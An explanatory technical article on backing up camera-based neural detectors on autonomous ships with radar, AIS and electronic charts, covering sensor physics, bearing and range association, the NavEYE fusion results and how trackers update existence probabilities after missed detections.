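# Backing learned camera detectors with radar, AIS and charts on autonomous ships

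## What cameras, radar, AIS and charts each tell a ship

Autonomous and highly automated ships watch the water around them with cameras, and neural networks called camera detectors pick out vessels, buoys and other objects in the images. The ships also use three older sources of information: radar; the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that transmits a vessel's identity, position, course and speed; and the electronic navigational chart (ENC), an official database of coastline, depths, buoys and other charted objects. Engineers call each source, together with its processing, a channel, and software on board compares the channels' outputs. *NavEYE* (2026), a recent system for crewed and uncrewed craft, first matches AIS reports with radar targets and then matches the result with objects in the camera images.

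The comparison matters because nobody can test a neural network against everything a ship will meet at sea. If radar picks up what the camera detector misses, the ship may be safe even with an imperfect detector, and its builder may argue that the detector needs less evidence of its own reliability. That argument depends on how often the camera detector and the other sources miss the same object.

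In a hypothetical encounter, a ferry is crossing a bay at 18 knots on a clear night. Three nautical miles ahead (about 5.5 km), almost on the ferry's track, a ten-metre wooden fishing boat lies stopped with its lights off and no AIS on board. The ferry will reach it in ten minutes. The visible-light camera's picture is nearly black, and the detector marks nothing in it. The thermal camera may show a warm patch a few pixels across, from the engine or the crew, which the detector may or may not mark. The radar receives a weak echo on some turns of its antenna and none on others. The AIS receiver picks up no signal from the boat, and the chart shows deep water and no obstruction. Together, these readings are very close to what the ferry would receive from an empty sea. AIS and the chart could not have revealed the boat in any weather, because it has no transmitter and charts do not record passing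 vessels.

CHIRP, a charity that publishes aviation and shipping incident reports, describes a loaded, conventionally crewed merchant ship that struck a wooden fishing vessel of less than 20 metres at 04:59, in the dark, with a calm sea, light traffic and more than eight nautical miles of visibility. The fishing crew escaped with minor injuries. According to the report, *Collision with Fishing Vessel*, the boat apparently never showed on one of the ship's radars. The watch had set both radars to the wrong ranges for their types, so the boat's small size and wooden hull were only part of the problem.

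### What a camera detector produces

A camera detector takes in an image and returns a list of boxes around parts of it, each with a class such as "vessel" or "buoy" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The detector is a neural network, which developers train on images with the objects already marked, adjusting its internal weights until its boxes closely match the marked ones. Because it learns from these examples rather than from written rules about what a fishing boat looks like, it can cope with boats of many shapes, but its developers find it hard to predict what it will do with a boat unlike any in the training images.

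The box's position in the image gives the object's direction. Distance is much harder to get from a single camera, which is one reason to use radar as well.

A detector can miss an object that is in view, or raise a false alarm by reporting an object where there is only a wave crest, a patch of glare or the reflection of a shore light. Lowering the threshold on the confidence score lets the detector report fainter objects, but also more wave crests. Misses are more serious for the fishing boat, but false alarms can lead to misses, because an operator whose ship keeps slowing down for waves will want to raise the threshold. A score of 0.9 can't be taken to mean that nine in ten such boxes are right unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. The detector processes many images during an approach, so a miss is dangerous mainly when it lasts until the ship has no room to turn.

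Most of the systems discussed here use visible-light cameras, thermal cameras or both. The survey *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives visible-light cameras a resolution of up to 4K and lists rain, snow, haze, low light and glare among the conditions that degrade them. Thermal cameras detect the heat that objects emit, so they work at night, but the survey puts their typical resolution at only 640 by 512 pixels, and a hot background or heavy rain can hide a target.

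### Radar and the target tracker

A marine radar sends out microwave pulses from a rotating antenna and receives their echoes. A pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after a delay t comes from a range R = ct/2. An echo from the fishing boat at three nautical miles arrives about 37 millionths of a second after the pulse left. The beam is narrow horizontally, so the direction the antenna was pointing gives the bearing relative to the ship's bow. The radar adds the ship's heading to get a compass bearing.

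Whether a radar receives an echo depends on the target's size, shape, composition and aspect, according to guidance for fishermen from ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. ATSB says that metal reflects better than wood, smooth hulls reflect poorly, and fibreglass is transparent to radar, though an engine or metal mast inside a fibreglass boat may still return an echo. A target's strength is measured by its radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would send back the same echo. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set minimum detection ranges in *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004). The table of detection ranges on the Dutch government site overheid.nl assumes a cross-section of 2.5 square metres for a ten-metre vessel at the higher of the two marine radar frequencies,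 compared with 5 for a typical navigation buoy. An earlier standard, IMO's *Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (1981), called for a radar with its antenna 15 metres above the sea to show a ten-metre vessel at three nautical miles. Both sets of figures apply only without clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves and rain, and they describe an assumed target, so a particular wooden boat may be harder to detect.

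Radar reflectors help ships detect small boats, but not reliably. Yachting Monthly reports on a notice from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which warns that a small boat may not be readily visible on ships' radars even with a reflector or an electronic target enhancer. The agency first issued the notice after three sailors died in August 2006, when their yacht *Ouzo* sank off the Isle of Wight after a night-time collision with the ferry *Pride of Bilbao*.

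Ships use two radar bands. X-band sets work near 9 GHz, with a wavelength of about 3 cm, and S-band sets near 3 GHz, at about 10 cm. The shorter wavelength gives a finer picture from a smaller antenna. Liu and colleagues put X-band resolution at 1 to 15 metres in range and 0.5 to 1 degree in bearing, and S-band at 10 to 30 metres and 1 to 2.3 degrees. One degree at three nautical miles is nearly 100 metres, so two boats side by side at that distance can merge into one echo. S-band works better through rain and snow but needs a larger antenna. According to *X-band versus S-band radars*, the smallest S-band antenna from the manufacturer Furuno is 9 feet long. Rain and snow weaken the X-band signal, according to the comparison table in the survey by Liu and colleagues, although the survey's text makes a stronger claim than the table supports, that X-band "will fail" in poor visibility. Darkness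 has no effect on either band.

Raw echoes are not yet reports of objects. The radar's processor discards echoes below a threshold and merges neighbouring ones into a single point, or plot. A target tracker then links the plots from one turn of the antenna to the next, roughly as follows:

1. When a plot appears that fits no known object, the tracker opens a tentative track.
2. After a second plot nearby, it estimates a course and speed and predicts where the object will be on the next turn.
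3. It searches a small area around the prediction. If it finds a plot there, it corrects the estimate, settling on a compromise between prediction and measurement.
4. After enough successes it confirms the track and reports it. After enough turns without a plot it deletes the track.

A track is an estimate of one object's position and motion, updated from repeated measurements. Requiring repeated echoes before confirming a track filters out many wave echoes, which seldom persist in one place or move steadily. But a fishing boat that returns an echo on only one antenna turn in four may never get a confirmed track either, and the radar channel then reports nothing even though the antenna received energy from the hull.

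### AIS

Radar and cameras can detect any object that reflects or emits enough energy, but AIS works only if the other vessel is transmitting. The vessel's transponder obtains a position, normally from a satellite receiver, and broadcasts it by VHF radio with the vessel's identity, course, speed and navigational status, such as "at anchor" or "engaged in fishing". Ships that must carry AIS use Class A equipment, which transmits at 12.5 watts according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Smaller craft often use the simpler Class B.

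The current technical standard, ITU's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), sets how often each class reports. A Class A ship sends its position every 10 seconds at up to 14 knots, every 6 seconds between 14 and 23 knots, and every 2 seconds above that. Below 23 knots, it reports more often while turning. At anchor, it reports every 3 minutes. A Class B unit on a boat doing 10 knots normally reports every 30 seconds. Vessels send their name, type and other fixed details every 6 minutes.

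IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002), part of the main international convention on ship safety, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume.) The chapter does not apply to warships, and it lets each flag state decide how far the equipment rules apply to fishing vessels and the smallest ships. An amendment of May 2026, IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026), keeps the same three groups. From 1 January 2028 it will let them carry a newer system, the VHF Data Exchange System, instead of AIS, and it requires ships to keep whichever system they have in operation at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information.

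National and regional rules fill some of the gap for fishing vessels. The Outlaw Ocean Project, a journalism organisation, quotes the European Union's requirement that EU fishing vessels longer than 15 metres carry AIS and keep it on. *Annex B* of the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's draft guidance (2026), still under consultation, exempts fishing vessels from the SOLAS equipment rules but requires foreign ones of 15 metres or more to carry AIS. It also exempts some small domestic passenger ships. The ten-metre boat in the ferry's path is shorter than the 15-metre threshold in both texts.

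A ship can therefore learn a lot from an AIS report but very little from the lack of one. Crews can switch the transponder off, and Liu and colleagues list false signals and radio interference among the weaknesses of AIS.

### The electronic chart

SOLAS defines a nautical chart as a map, book or "specially compiled database" that a government or its hydrographic office issues for navigation. An electronic navigational chart (ENC) is a database of objects with coordinates and attributes, including coastline, depth contours and soundings, rocks and wrecks, buoys and lights with their colours and flash patterns, bridges, traffic lanes and restricted areas. The ship's chart display draws its picture from these records, and other software can query them directly, for example to find every buoy within two miles.

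A chart contains only what surveyors and authorities had recorded by its last update, so a buoy that has dragged its anchor stays in its old place on the chart until somebody reports it. To use the chart as a channel, the ship must also know its own position and heading. The chart is still the only channel from which the ship can know in advance which fixed objects to expect.

### The duty of lookout

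All this equipment helps a ship meet an old legal duty. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations, *COLREG* (2026), requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the circumstances. The copy of the rule in the Government of Western Australia's *Prevention of Collisions at Sea Regulations 1983* (1983) gives the purpose as "a full appraisal of the situation" and of the risk of collision. The rule applies in every condition of visibility and does not rank the means, and an officer who sees nothing on the radar must still look out of the window.

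On a crewed ship, a camera detector is one more aid to the lookout, and the officer remains responsible for appraising the situation. On a ship with an empty bridge, the camera, radar, AIS and charts have to provide the lookout themselves. The IMO adopted a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships in 2026, and the *Brief* from ABS, the American classification society, gives 1 January 2032 as the target for a mandatory one. *Sensors and AI Techniques for Situational Awareness in Autonomous Ships* (Thombre, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points out that perception on such ships must monitor the integrity of the sensor system as well as the surroundings. On a crewed bridge, monitoring the sensors falls largely to the officer, who notices when the radar picture looks wrong.

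### Duplicated, diverse and independent

The argument for backing a camera detector with radar, AIS and charts is that they work on such different principles that they should seldom fail on the same object. A camera needs light or a difference in temperature, radar needs a surface that reflects microwaves, AIS needs a working transmitter, and a chart needs an earlier survey. Darkness stops a visible-light camera from working but doesn't affect radar, and a broken AIS transmitter doesn't affect the camera.

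Duplicated equipment, such as two identical radars, gives weaker protection than diverse equipment, which relies on different principles, as a camera and a radar do. If the motor of one radar seizes, the other carries on, but a hull that reflects too little for the first will also reflect too little for the second. This weakness is more pronounced with software. Two cameras side by side, feeding two copies of the same network, protect against a dead camera but hardly at all against a boat that the network does not recognise. An X-band and an S-band radar fall somewhere between duplicated and diverse equipment, since rain affects them differently but both need an echo.

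SOLAS requires ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and upwards to supplement their 9 GHz radar with a 3 GHz radar or, where the flag state considers it appropriate, a second 9 GHz one. The second set must be "functionally independent" of the first, which means that a breakdown in one must not disable the other. This requirement does not ensure that the second radar will show a boat that the first has missed.

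Statistical independence is a stricter property than diversity, and it describes how the channels fail rather than how they are built. Two channels fail independently if, in a given kind of encounter, knowing that one has missed the object doesn't change the probability that the other has missed it too. Diversity is a reason to hope for independence, but an engineer who can confirm diversity from the drawings still needs evidence from encounters to confirm independence.

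A fishing boat's small size makes it harder to detect by thermal camera, radar and AIS, even though the three have almost no physics in common. The boat covers only a few pixels in the thermal image. Its size also weakens the radar echo, and its wooden hull weakens it further. AIS rules are based on tonnage and length, so they exempt the vessels that are hardest to detect with cameras and radar.

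## Matching camera detections to radar and AIS targets by bearing and range

A camera detector marks boxes in an image, while radar and AIS give positions at sea. To compare them, software has to convert one kind of measurement into the other and then decide which box belongs with which target, a step engineers call association. If this step goes wrong, the software may attach a distant freighter's name, course and distance to a fishing boat just ahead.

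### From pixel to bearing

Most systems treat the camera as a pinhole: light from each object travels in a straight line through a single point and lands on the image. If the image is W pixels wide and the horizontal field of view is F, the focal length in pixels is

f = W / (2 tan(F/2))

and an object u pixels to the right of the image centre lies to the right of the camera's axis by the angle

α = arctan(u / f).

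Adding the camera's mounting angle and the ship's heading to α gives a compass bearing, which software can compare with the bearing of a radar or AIS target.

The camera in the *NavEYE* study produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a field of view of 62.82 degrees, so its focal length f is about 1,572 pixels. A boat 400 pixels right of centre is therefore 14.3 degrees off the camera's axis. Near the centre, one pixel covers 0.036 degrees, or about 1.2 metres at one nautical mile.

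A simpler formula divides the field of view equally among the pixels. *Low Altitude Georeferencing for Imaging Sensors in Maritime Tracking* (Helgesen, Brekke and colleagues, 2020) uses it with 24-degree lenses, where the error is less than a tenth of a degree. On NavEYE's wider lens, it would put the same boat at 13.1 degrees, an error of more than a degree.

### From waterline to range

Distance takes one more assumption, that the object floats on a flat sea. The line from the camera to the object's waterline then points below the horizontal by an angle θ, where tan θ = h/R, h is the camera's height above the water and R is the distance. For small angles in radians, this becomes

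R = h / θ

and a small error δθ in the angle produces a range error of about

δR = (R² / h) δθ.

Doubling the distance quadruples the error, and doubling the camera's height only halves it.

NavEYE's camera is 12.5 metres above the water. At one nautical mile, a boat's waterline is 0.39 degrees below the horizontal, which is fewer than 11 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated range by about 175 metres. At three miles, where the unlit fishing boat lay in the earlier example, the waterline is only 3.5 pixels below the horizontal, so a one-pixel error could put the boat anywhere from 4.3 to 7.7 km away. The flat-sea formula also ignores the curve of the Earth, which shifts the waterline by more than half a pixel at that distance.

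IMO's radar standard requires radar to measure range to within 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater, and bearing to within one degree. The table compares those limits with a one-pixel error from NavEYE's camera, assuming the radar is set to the smallest standard range scale that reaches the target.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Camera: one pixel in range | Camera: one pixel across | Radar limit in range | Radar limit across |
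|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 m | 0.6 m | 30 m | 16 m |
| 1 | 175 m | 1.2 m | 30 m | 32 m |
| 2 | 700 m | 2.4 m | 56 m | 65 m |
| 3 | 1,570 m | 3.5 m | 56 m | 97 m |

A radar can be more accurate than the standard requires. *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (2024) lists, among other published results, an error of 6.5 metres at 1,000 metres for a radar antenna combined with GPS.

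Radar measures range well and a camera measures bearing well, so together they can fix a position better than either could alone. But this difference also makes them poor checks on each other, because beyond a mile or so, a camera box on the right bearing is compatible with a radar echo at almost any distance along that line. A match at that range therefore depends mostly on bearing.

### Errors from the ship's own motion

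Assuming an error of only one pixel is optimistic on a moving ship, because θ is measured from the true horizontal and the camera tilts with the deck. If the software's pitch estimate is wrong by 0.1 degrees, a boat one mile away appears to be at 1,470 or 2,500 metres, depending on the direction of the error. An error of 0.39 degrees can place the boat's waterline on the horizontal, where the formula gives an infinite range. A roll error rotates the picture about its centre, so it matters most near the edges. A roll error of 0.1 degrees shifts an object that is 800 pixels from the centre up or down by 1.4 pixels, which changes its estimated range by about 240 metres at one mile.

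Heading errors affect the bearing. IMO allows the radar picture to be misaligned by up to half a degree, not counting compass errors. In the camera image, half a degree is about 14 pixels, or 16 metres at one mile. When the camera and radar use the same wrong heading, their bearings still agree with each other but not with the positions that other ships send by AIS.

Gorad, Hassan and Särkkä (2023), in *Vessel Bearing Estimation Using Visible and Thermal Imaging*, measured the error in camera bearings relative to AIS aboard the *Megastar*, a ferry between Helsinki and Tallinn. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.43 degrees for the visible-light camera and 0.28 for the thermal one. The visible-light error spans about 40 pixels, so image resolution contributed little to it. Combining the cameras and smoothing the result reduced the error to 0.17 degrees, but the smoother works backwards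 through recorded data, so a ship could not get that estimate in real time.

Gorad and colleagues had AIS data for only one passing ship, the *Viking XPRS*, and they had used AIS bearings to calibrate the cameras' fields of view and mounting angles. When they met another ferry, for which they had no AIS data, the two cameras' bearings differed by a few degrees. They suggest that the ferry was too close, and attribute a sudden jump in the thermal camera's bearing to the camera panning. It is also hard to take a precise bearing on a large ship at close range. A 150-metre hull seen side-on at one mile spans more than four degrees, and the centre of its detection box may not line up with its AIS antenna.

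### Tracking from camera positions

Georeferencing converts a position in an image to a position on a map. Helgesen and colleagues tested it on a small aluminium boat and a kayak 100 to 400 metres away, using a visible-light and a thermal camera three metres above the water. After the detector had drawn a box, an edge filter and a line finder searched for the waterline, because the bottom of the box was not precise enough. The software then extended a line from the camera through the waterline pixel until it met the sea. It converted the uncertainty from pixels to metres and passed the position and its uncertainty to a tracker, which also estimated the probability that each tracked object was real, called its existence probability.

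With cameras so low, one pixel at 400 metres covers about 18 metres of range for the visible-light camera and 70 for the thermal one. Helgesen and colleagues found that small pixel errors could displace a boat by tens of metres. Even so, the thermal camera established tracks in about 5 seconds on average, compared with 15 for the radar, and the visible-light camera needed 1.4 seconds by day. The cameras also left the targets untracked for less time in total than the radar did.

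The cameras' tracks were less steady than the radar's, however. The thermal camera's tracks broke 341 times and the visible-light camera's 170 times, compared with 28 for the radar, and both cameras' tracks were more than 15 metres from the true position for much longer. The thermal camera produced 113 false tracks and the visible-light camera 87, compared with the radar's 20. Some false tracks may have come from sea birds, and others from real boats that counted as false because they carried no GPS logger. The cameras stood on land, so the trial did not include the pitch and roll errors that dominate at sea.

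Later systems run aboard vessels. *Heterogeneous multi-sensor tracking for an autonomous surface vehicle in a littoral environment* (2022) describes sensor fusion on milliAmpere, a Norwegian research ferry. In *Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel* (2025), researchers at the institute SINTEF and the company Kongsberg used two radars and 12 cameras on a working commercial ship. Their tracker estimates separately whether each type of sensor can detect an object, so it can keep a track when one type cannot. The researchers report better accuracy than with a single sensor, but they had no independent record of the objects' true positions.

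### Learning distance instead of calculating it

Another approach is to train the detector to estimate distance from the object's appearance, without measuring the camera's tilt. Kiefer, Quan and Zell (2025), in *Approximate Supervised Object Distance Estimation on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, added a distance output to a standard detector. They trained it partly on distances people had judged by eye, and tested it on objects whose distances they worked out from GPS and charts. The detector's mean error was 14.9 metres, compared with 35.2 metres for a calculation from pitch and roll.

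The advantage may be smaller than those figures suggest. In a separate breakdown by distance, the same detector's average error was 15 metres for buoys within 100 metres and 129 metres for those 400 to 500 metres away. The overall mean of 14.9 metres is lower than the error in even the nearest band, so the two results must come from different images or different measures. When Kiefer and colleagues raised the weight on distance in training a hundredfold, the distance error halved, but the detection score (mean average precision, which penalises both misses and false alarms) fell from 89.5% to 72.1%. A ship with a working radar would be worse off accepting more missed boats in return for better camera ranges.

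*3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same task, in which the best relative error in the distances to buoys was 14.5%. If that error held at one nautical mile, a camera with NavEYE's height and resolution would need a total angular error below about 0.06 degrees, or a pixel and a half, to match it using the formula R = h/θ. Estimating distance from geometry is easier with a camera on land, where its tilt is constant. *Marine vessel tracking using a monocular camera* (2021) reported an average error of 5.55 metres per 100 metres of distance with such a camera.

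Estimating distance from the bounding box's width and the ship's known length is less reliable. According to *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications* (2023), reflections and weather can change the size of the box, and a ship pointing at the camera shows its breadth instead of its length.

### Deciding which measurements belong together

The software has to bring the measurements to the same moment before matching them. A ship at 12 knots may send its AIS position only every 10 seconds, during which it travels 62 metres. If it is crossing the bow a mile away, its AIS position can lag behind its position in the camera image by 1.9 degrees, or more than 50 pixels. Systems usually correct for this by moving each old position forward along the ship's last reported course at its last reported speed. NavEYE does this once a second, using the time of the video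 frame as its reference. The prediction is poor for a ship that has just begun to turn.

The software then rules out implausible pairs with a gate, a limit on how far two measurements may differ and still count as a possible match. Differences in degrees, metres and knots can't simply be added together, so it divides each by the error expected in that quantity. With independent errors, the combined difference is the Mahalanobis distance:

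D = √[(d₁/σ₁)² + (d₂/σ₂)² + …]

where each d is a difference and each σ the expected error in it. A gate of 3 keeps a pair only if D is 3 or less. If the σ values are too small, the gate will split one boat into two objects, and if they are too large, it will let neighbouring boats be confused.

Several pairs may pass the gate. If each box were matched to its nearest track, two boxes could end up with the same one, so many systems require one-to-one pairs. They fill a grid with a mismatch score for every possible pair, then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, to find the set of pairs with the lowest total score. Ten boxes and ten tracks can be completely paired in more than 3.6 million ways, and the algorithm finds the best without trying them all. Pairs outside the gate get a prohibitively high score, which lets a box or a track stay unmatched. Software can also match buoys in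 the image to buoys on the chart, a task in the *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026).

An invented example with two ships almost in line shows how one-to-one matching can help. The ship's tracker places vessel A one mile away at 10.0 degrees off the bow, and vessel B two miles away at 10.4 degrees. A heading error shifts both camera bearings by 0.3 degrees, so the detection boxes appear at 10.3 and 10.7 degrees. Matching each box to the track with the nearest bearing would assign both to B. One-to-one matching gives each box a different track and chooses the pairs with the smallest total difference in bearing. It gets both right, because the correct pairs differ by a total of 0.6 degrees and the swapped pairs by 0.8.

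If the detector misses B, only the box at 10.3 degrees remains, and matching by bearing alone would assign it to B. The ship would then label the nearer vessel in the image as the farther one, and A's track would appear to have no matching camera detection. Using range as well can prevent this. A's waterline should be 0.387 degrees below the horizontal and B's 0.193. With expected errors of 0.3 degrees in bearing and 0.1 degrees in waterline angle, and the waterline measured correctly, D is 1.0 for A and almost 2.0 for B. Both pass a gate of 3, but A is the better match. A pitch error of about 0.07 degrees, or two pixels, is enough to make B the better match again.

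### NavEYE's method and results

To pair AIS reports with radar targets, NavEYE's developers, at Wuhan University of Technology, compare latitude, longitude, speed and course, apply a gate of 3 and use the Hungarian algorithm. They then merge each matched pair into a single track and match the tracks to the camera's boxes, with the cost

k = w₁ × (bearing difference) + w₂ × (distance difference).

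The method expresses the bearing difference as a fraction of the largest error allowed. For the distance difference, it compares the track's distance, as a fraction of the radar's current maximum range, with the height of the bottom of the box in the image, as a fraction of the image height. It does not use R = h/θ for this comparison.

The system was tested on MAPFusion, a dataset recorded on a voyage near Zhoushan, China. It contains 135 minutes of synchronised video, radar, AIS and own-ship data from open water, narrow channels, and ports or anchorages. People labelled 1,783 images, marking 75,781 matches between AIS and radar, and 5,541 matches between a camera box and an AIS-radar track.

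In the first stage, 83% of the method's proposed AIS-radar pairs were correct, and it found 80% of the true pairs. An older probabilistic method found 84% of the true pairs, but only 58% of its proposed pairs were correct. Matching on position alone gave 63% correct pairs, and adding speed and course raised this to 83%. The gate's wide position tolerance helps explain the improvement. Its expected error in latitude is 0.005, which in degrees is about 560 metres, so two reports with the same speed and course can pass the gate while more than 1,600 metres apart.

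Merging the sources gave more accurate positions for the one ship that carried a GPS logger for comparison. The root-mean-square error was 70 metres for the merged track, 87 for AIS alone and 215 for radar alone. The published weighting formula doesn't fit this result. Its printed constants give radar less than one part in 8,000 of the weight, which would make the merged position almost identical to the AIS position, so a misprint seems likely.

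When AIS drops out, NavEYE blends a position predicted from the merged track with the radar position, gradually shifting the weight to the radar. In a simulated loss of AIS, this reduced the jump in position from 210 metres to 23 metres.

The table gives the share of labelled matches between boxes and tracks that each version of the second stage got right.

| Matching by | Open water | Narrow channel | Port or anchorage | All |
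|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing, nearest track | 75.6% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 31.5% |
| Bearing, one-to-one | 75.6% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 32.3% |
| Bearing and distance, nearest track | 96.5% | 68.6% | 60.7% | 73.1% |
| Bearing and distance, one-to-one (NavEYE) | 96.5% | 74.9% | 80.4% | 83.1% |

One-to-one matching made no difference in open water but added almost 20 percentage points in port, where ships lie close together. Using distance as well as bearing brought the largest gain, though part of it may reflect a weak starting point. The developers partly blame the poor results from bearing alone on errors in the camera's installation, and engineers can measure and correct such errors if they are constant.

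The distance term also seems unable to separate two ships in line. If the camera's 10-degree tilt is downwards, every waterline more than half a mile away has an image value close to 0.75. With a maximum radar range of six miles, tracks at one and two miles have values of 0.17 and 0.33. Both ways of pairing two boxes with these tracks then have the same total distance cost, so the match depends on the bearing. The gain must come from other arrangements of ships and may not carry over to another camera or radar setting.

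### How far the NavEYE result carries

MAPFusion used radar in manual plotting mode, in which an operator selects the echoes to track. An unattended ship would have to select them automatically from candidates that include wave echoes. MAPFusion does not test this step, which is the hardest part of radar tracking.

The developers also chose the weights and the cost limit separately for each kind of water, setting the limit at 0.85 in open water and 0.50 in narrow channels. A ship entering a channel would need a way to recognise which settings applied. The developers used all the images from the voyage for testing, which left none for choosing the settings independently, so 83% may be optimistic even for similar waters.

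NavEYE's bearing formula subtracts the ship's course over ground (the direction it is moving) when it should subtract the heading (the direction the bow and camera point). According to the paper, this value came from the gyrocompass, which measures heading, so the mistake may be only in the wording. If the software did use course, a 2-knot current from the side would cause a bearing error of about 11 degrees, or more than 300 pixels, for a ship making 10 knots through the water.

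The developers say that the data come mainly from normal visibility and light, and that camera pitch or waves hiding the waterline could cause errors in the distance measurement. In these conditions, training the detector on ship images raised its detection score from 58% to 91%, and using the full image resolution raised it to 94%.

The 83% matching score leaves out the encounters that matter most for backing up a camera detector, those in which a boat had no box in the image or no track from radar or AIS. Each of the 5,541 labelled pairs has both, so missing such a boat could not lower the score.

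## What the ship does when camera and radar disagree

After association, some camera boxes have no matching radar or AIS target, and some targets have no matching box. The ship must still decide whether something is there, and whether to hold its course, slow down or turn. Engineers call the rules for these decisions arbitration.

### What each disagreement can mean

| Reports | Innocent explanation | Dangerous explanation |
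|---|---|---|
| Camera only | A wave crest, glare or a reflected shore light | A wooden or fibreglass boat with a very weak echo |
| Radar only | Echoes from waves or rain | A vessel that the detector misses because of fog, darkness or gaps in its training |
| Camera and radar, in different positions | One boat, with a misaligned camera or a time lag | Two boats, each reported by only one channel |
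| Camera and AIS, with different classes | The detector has misread a few distant pixels | The software has attached a vessel's identity to the wrong object |
| AIS only | The vessel is out of range or behind a headland | Camera and radar both miss the vessel, or its reported position is false |

The thesis *Feature-based object tracking in maritime scenes* points out that mariners rely on sight for craft with weak radar echoes, so ignoring every camera report without an echo would waste much of the camera's value. When only radar reports an object, it is acting as the camera detector's backup, so a rule that lets the camera overrule radar can remove that backup just when the ship needs it.

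When the camera and radar positions differ, the software can mistakenly merge two real boats, so that one vanishes from the ship's picture, or split one boat in two, so that the ship steers around a boat that doesn't exist. Keeping both objects for a while is usually safer. If other vessels in view show the same offset between camera and radar, the cause is more likely to be a misaligned camera.

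Radar does not classify objects, so class conflicts arise mainly between the camera and AIS or the chart. Motion settles some of them. For example, an object that the detector labels a buoy but radar tracks at four knots is not a buoy. A stopped boat labelled as a buoy is a harder case, because it may start its engine as the ship passes close by. A cautious system would treat both classes as possible and leave the larger of the two clearances. If the camera detector reports a sailing boat where AIS reports a tanker, the software should also check whether the two reports refer to the same vessel.

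*Multi-Target Tracking and Detection, fusing RADAR and AIS Signals* (Miao, El Amam and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of ten targets with built-in conflicts between radar and AIS. One target was invisible to all three simulated radars, and another had no AIS. The tracker updates a single set of possible targets with each source in turn, so either source can add a target.

### How a tracker weighs a missed detection

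Many ship trackers belong to a family called integrated probabilistic data association (IPDA). They keep an existence probability, r, for each track, which is the estimated probability that the track follows a real target. They confirm the track when r rises above one threshold and delete it when r falls below another. The joint version, JIPDA, considers neighbouring tracks together.

Blom, Mušicki and Bloem (2005), in *Joint Integrated PDA Avoiding Track Coalescence*, set out the underlying model. On each scan, a real object produces a detection with probability P, and false detections appear at random with a known average density. The effect of a miss follows from Bayes' rule. If a scan produces no detection near the track, there are two possibilities:

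- The object exists and the sensor missed it, with probability r(1 − P).
- The object does not exist, with probability 1 − r, and there was nothing to detect.

The new existence probability is the first as a share of the total:

r′ = r(1 − P) / [r(1 − P) + (1 − r)] = r(1 − P) / (1 − rP)

Each miss multiplies the odds, r/(1 − r), by 1 − P. A miss is therefore strong evidence against the track if the sensor nearly always detects such objects, but weak evidence if it seldom does.

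A detection near the track multiplies the odds that a boat is there by 1 − P + Pg/λ, where P is the probability of detecting a boat that is present, g is the tracker's predicted probability density at the detection's position, and λ is the density of false detections. In the simulation by Blom and colleagues, P was 0.9 and there was one false detection per 10,000 square metres. If the expected error is 10 metres in each direction (an invented figure), a detection exactly where the tracker predicted it multiplies the odds by about 14. With ten times as many false detections, it multiplies them by only 1.5, so a single radar echo among breaking waves is weak evidence of a boat.

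The same simulation shows why neighbouring tracks need to be handled jointly. Two targets crossed at an angle of 10 degrees, and the researchers counted how often each tracker still followed both correctly afterwards. IPDA, which handles each track separately, failed in all 811 runs, and its two tracks merged in 801 of them. JIPDA, which handles them jointly, succeeded in 372 of 815 runs, and the researchers' improved version succeeded in 579 of 816. After tracks merge, the camera may show two boats while the tracker effectively follows only one, even though the radar has detected both.

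### When the camera model is overconfident

As an example with invented values, suppose radar has established a vessel with r = 0.9, and fog then closes in. The tracker still uses the camera's clear-weather detection probability, P = 0.9, although the true value in the fog is 0.2. The camera detector then detects nothing in two successive images.

| | Assumed P = 0.9 | True P = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
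| Before the misses | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After one miss | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| After two misses | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The Norwegian ferry milliAmpere 2 deletes a track when the estimated probability that the vessel exists falls below 0.1, according to Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023) in *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*. With that threshold, if the tracker's assumed probability that the camera detects a vessel is too high, two empty camera images would delete the track of a real vessel that radar had been following correctly, leaving the ship less safe than if the camera had been switched off.

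*Estimation of Target Detectability for Maritime Target Tracking in the PDA Framework* (2019) warns that a radar tracker may also drop a vessel if it ignores how the vessel's detection probability changes with the sea state and its orientation. The paper proposes two ways to estimate detectability during tracking, one from the number of measurements near the track and the other from how well those measurements fit it. Both performed significantly better than conventional integrated probabilistic data association (IPDA).

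Even with the correct average P, the tracker can lower r too far if the camera is fast. The formula treats each miss as independent of the last, but a boat that fog hides in one image will almost certainly be hidden in the next, a fifth of a second later. Twelve images might arrive during one turn of a radar antenna. With P at its true value of 0.2, twelve misses would reduce r from 0.9 to 0.38, because the tracker would count the same fog as new evidence each time.

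One remedy is to use only one camera result per radar rotation. Another is to estimate separately whether the object exists and whether the sensor can currently detect it. *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019) did this with lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras, and *Multitarget Tracking with Multiple Models and Visibility* (2021) tested the idea on radar data from collision-avoidance experiments. The SINTEF and Kongsberg tracker in *Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel* also does this.

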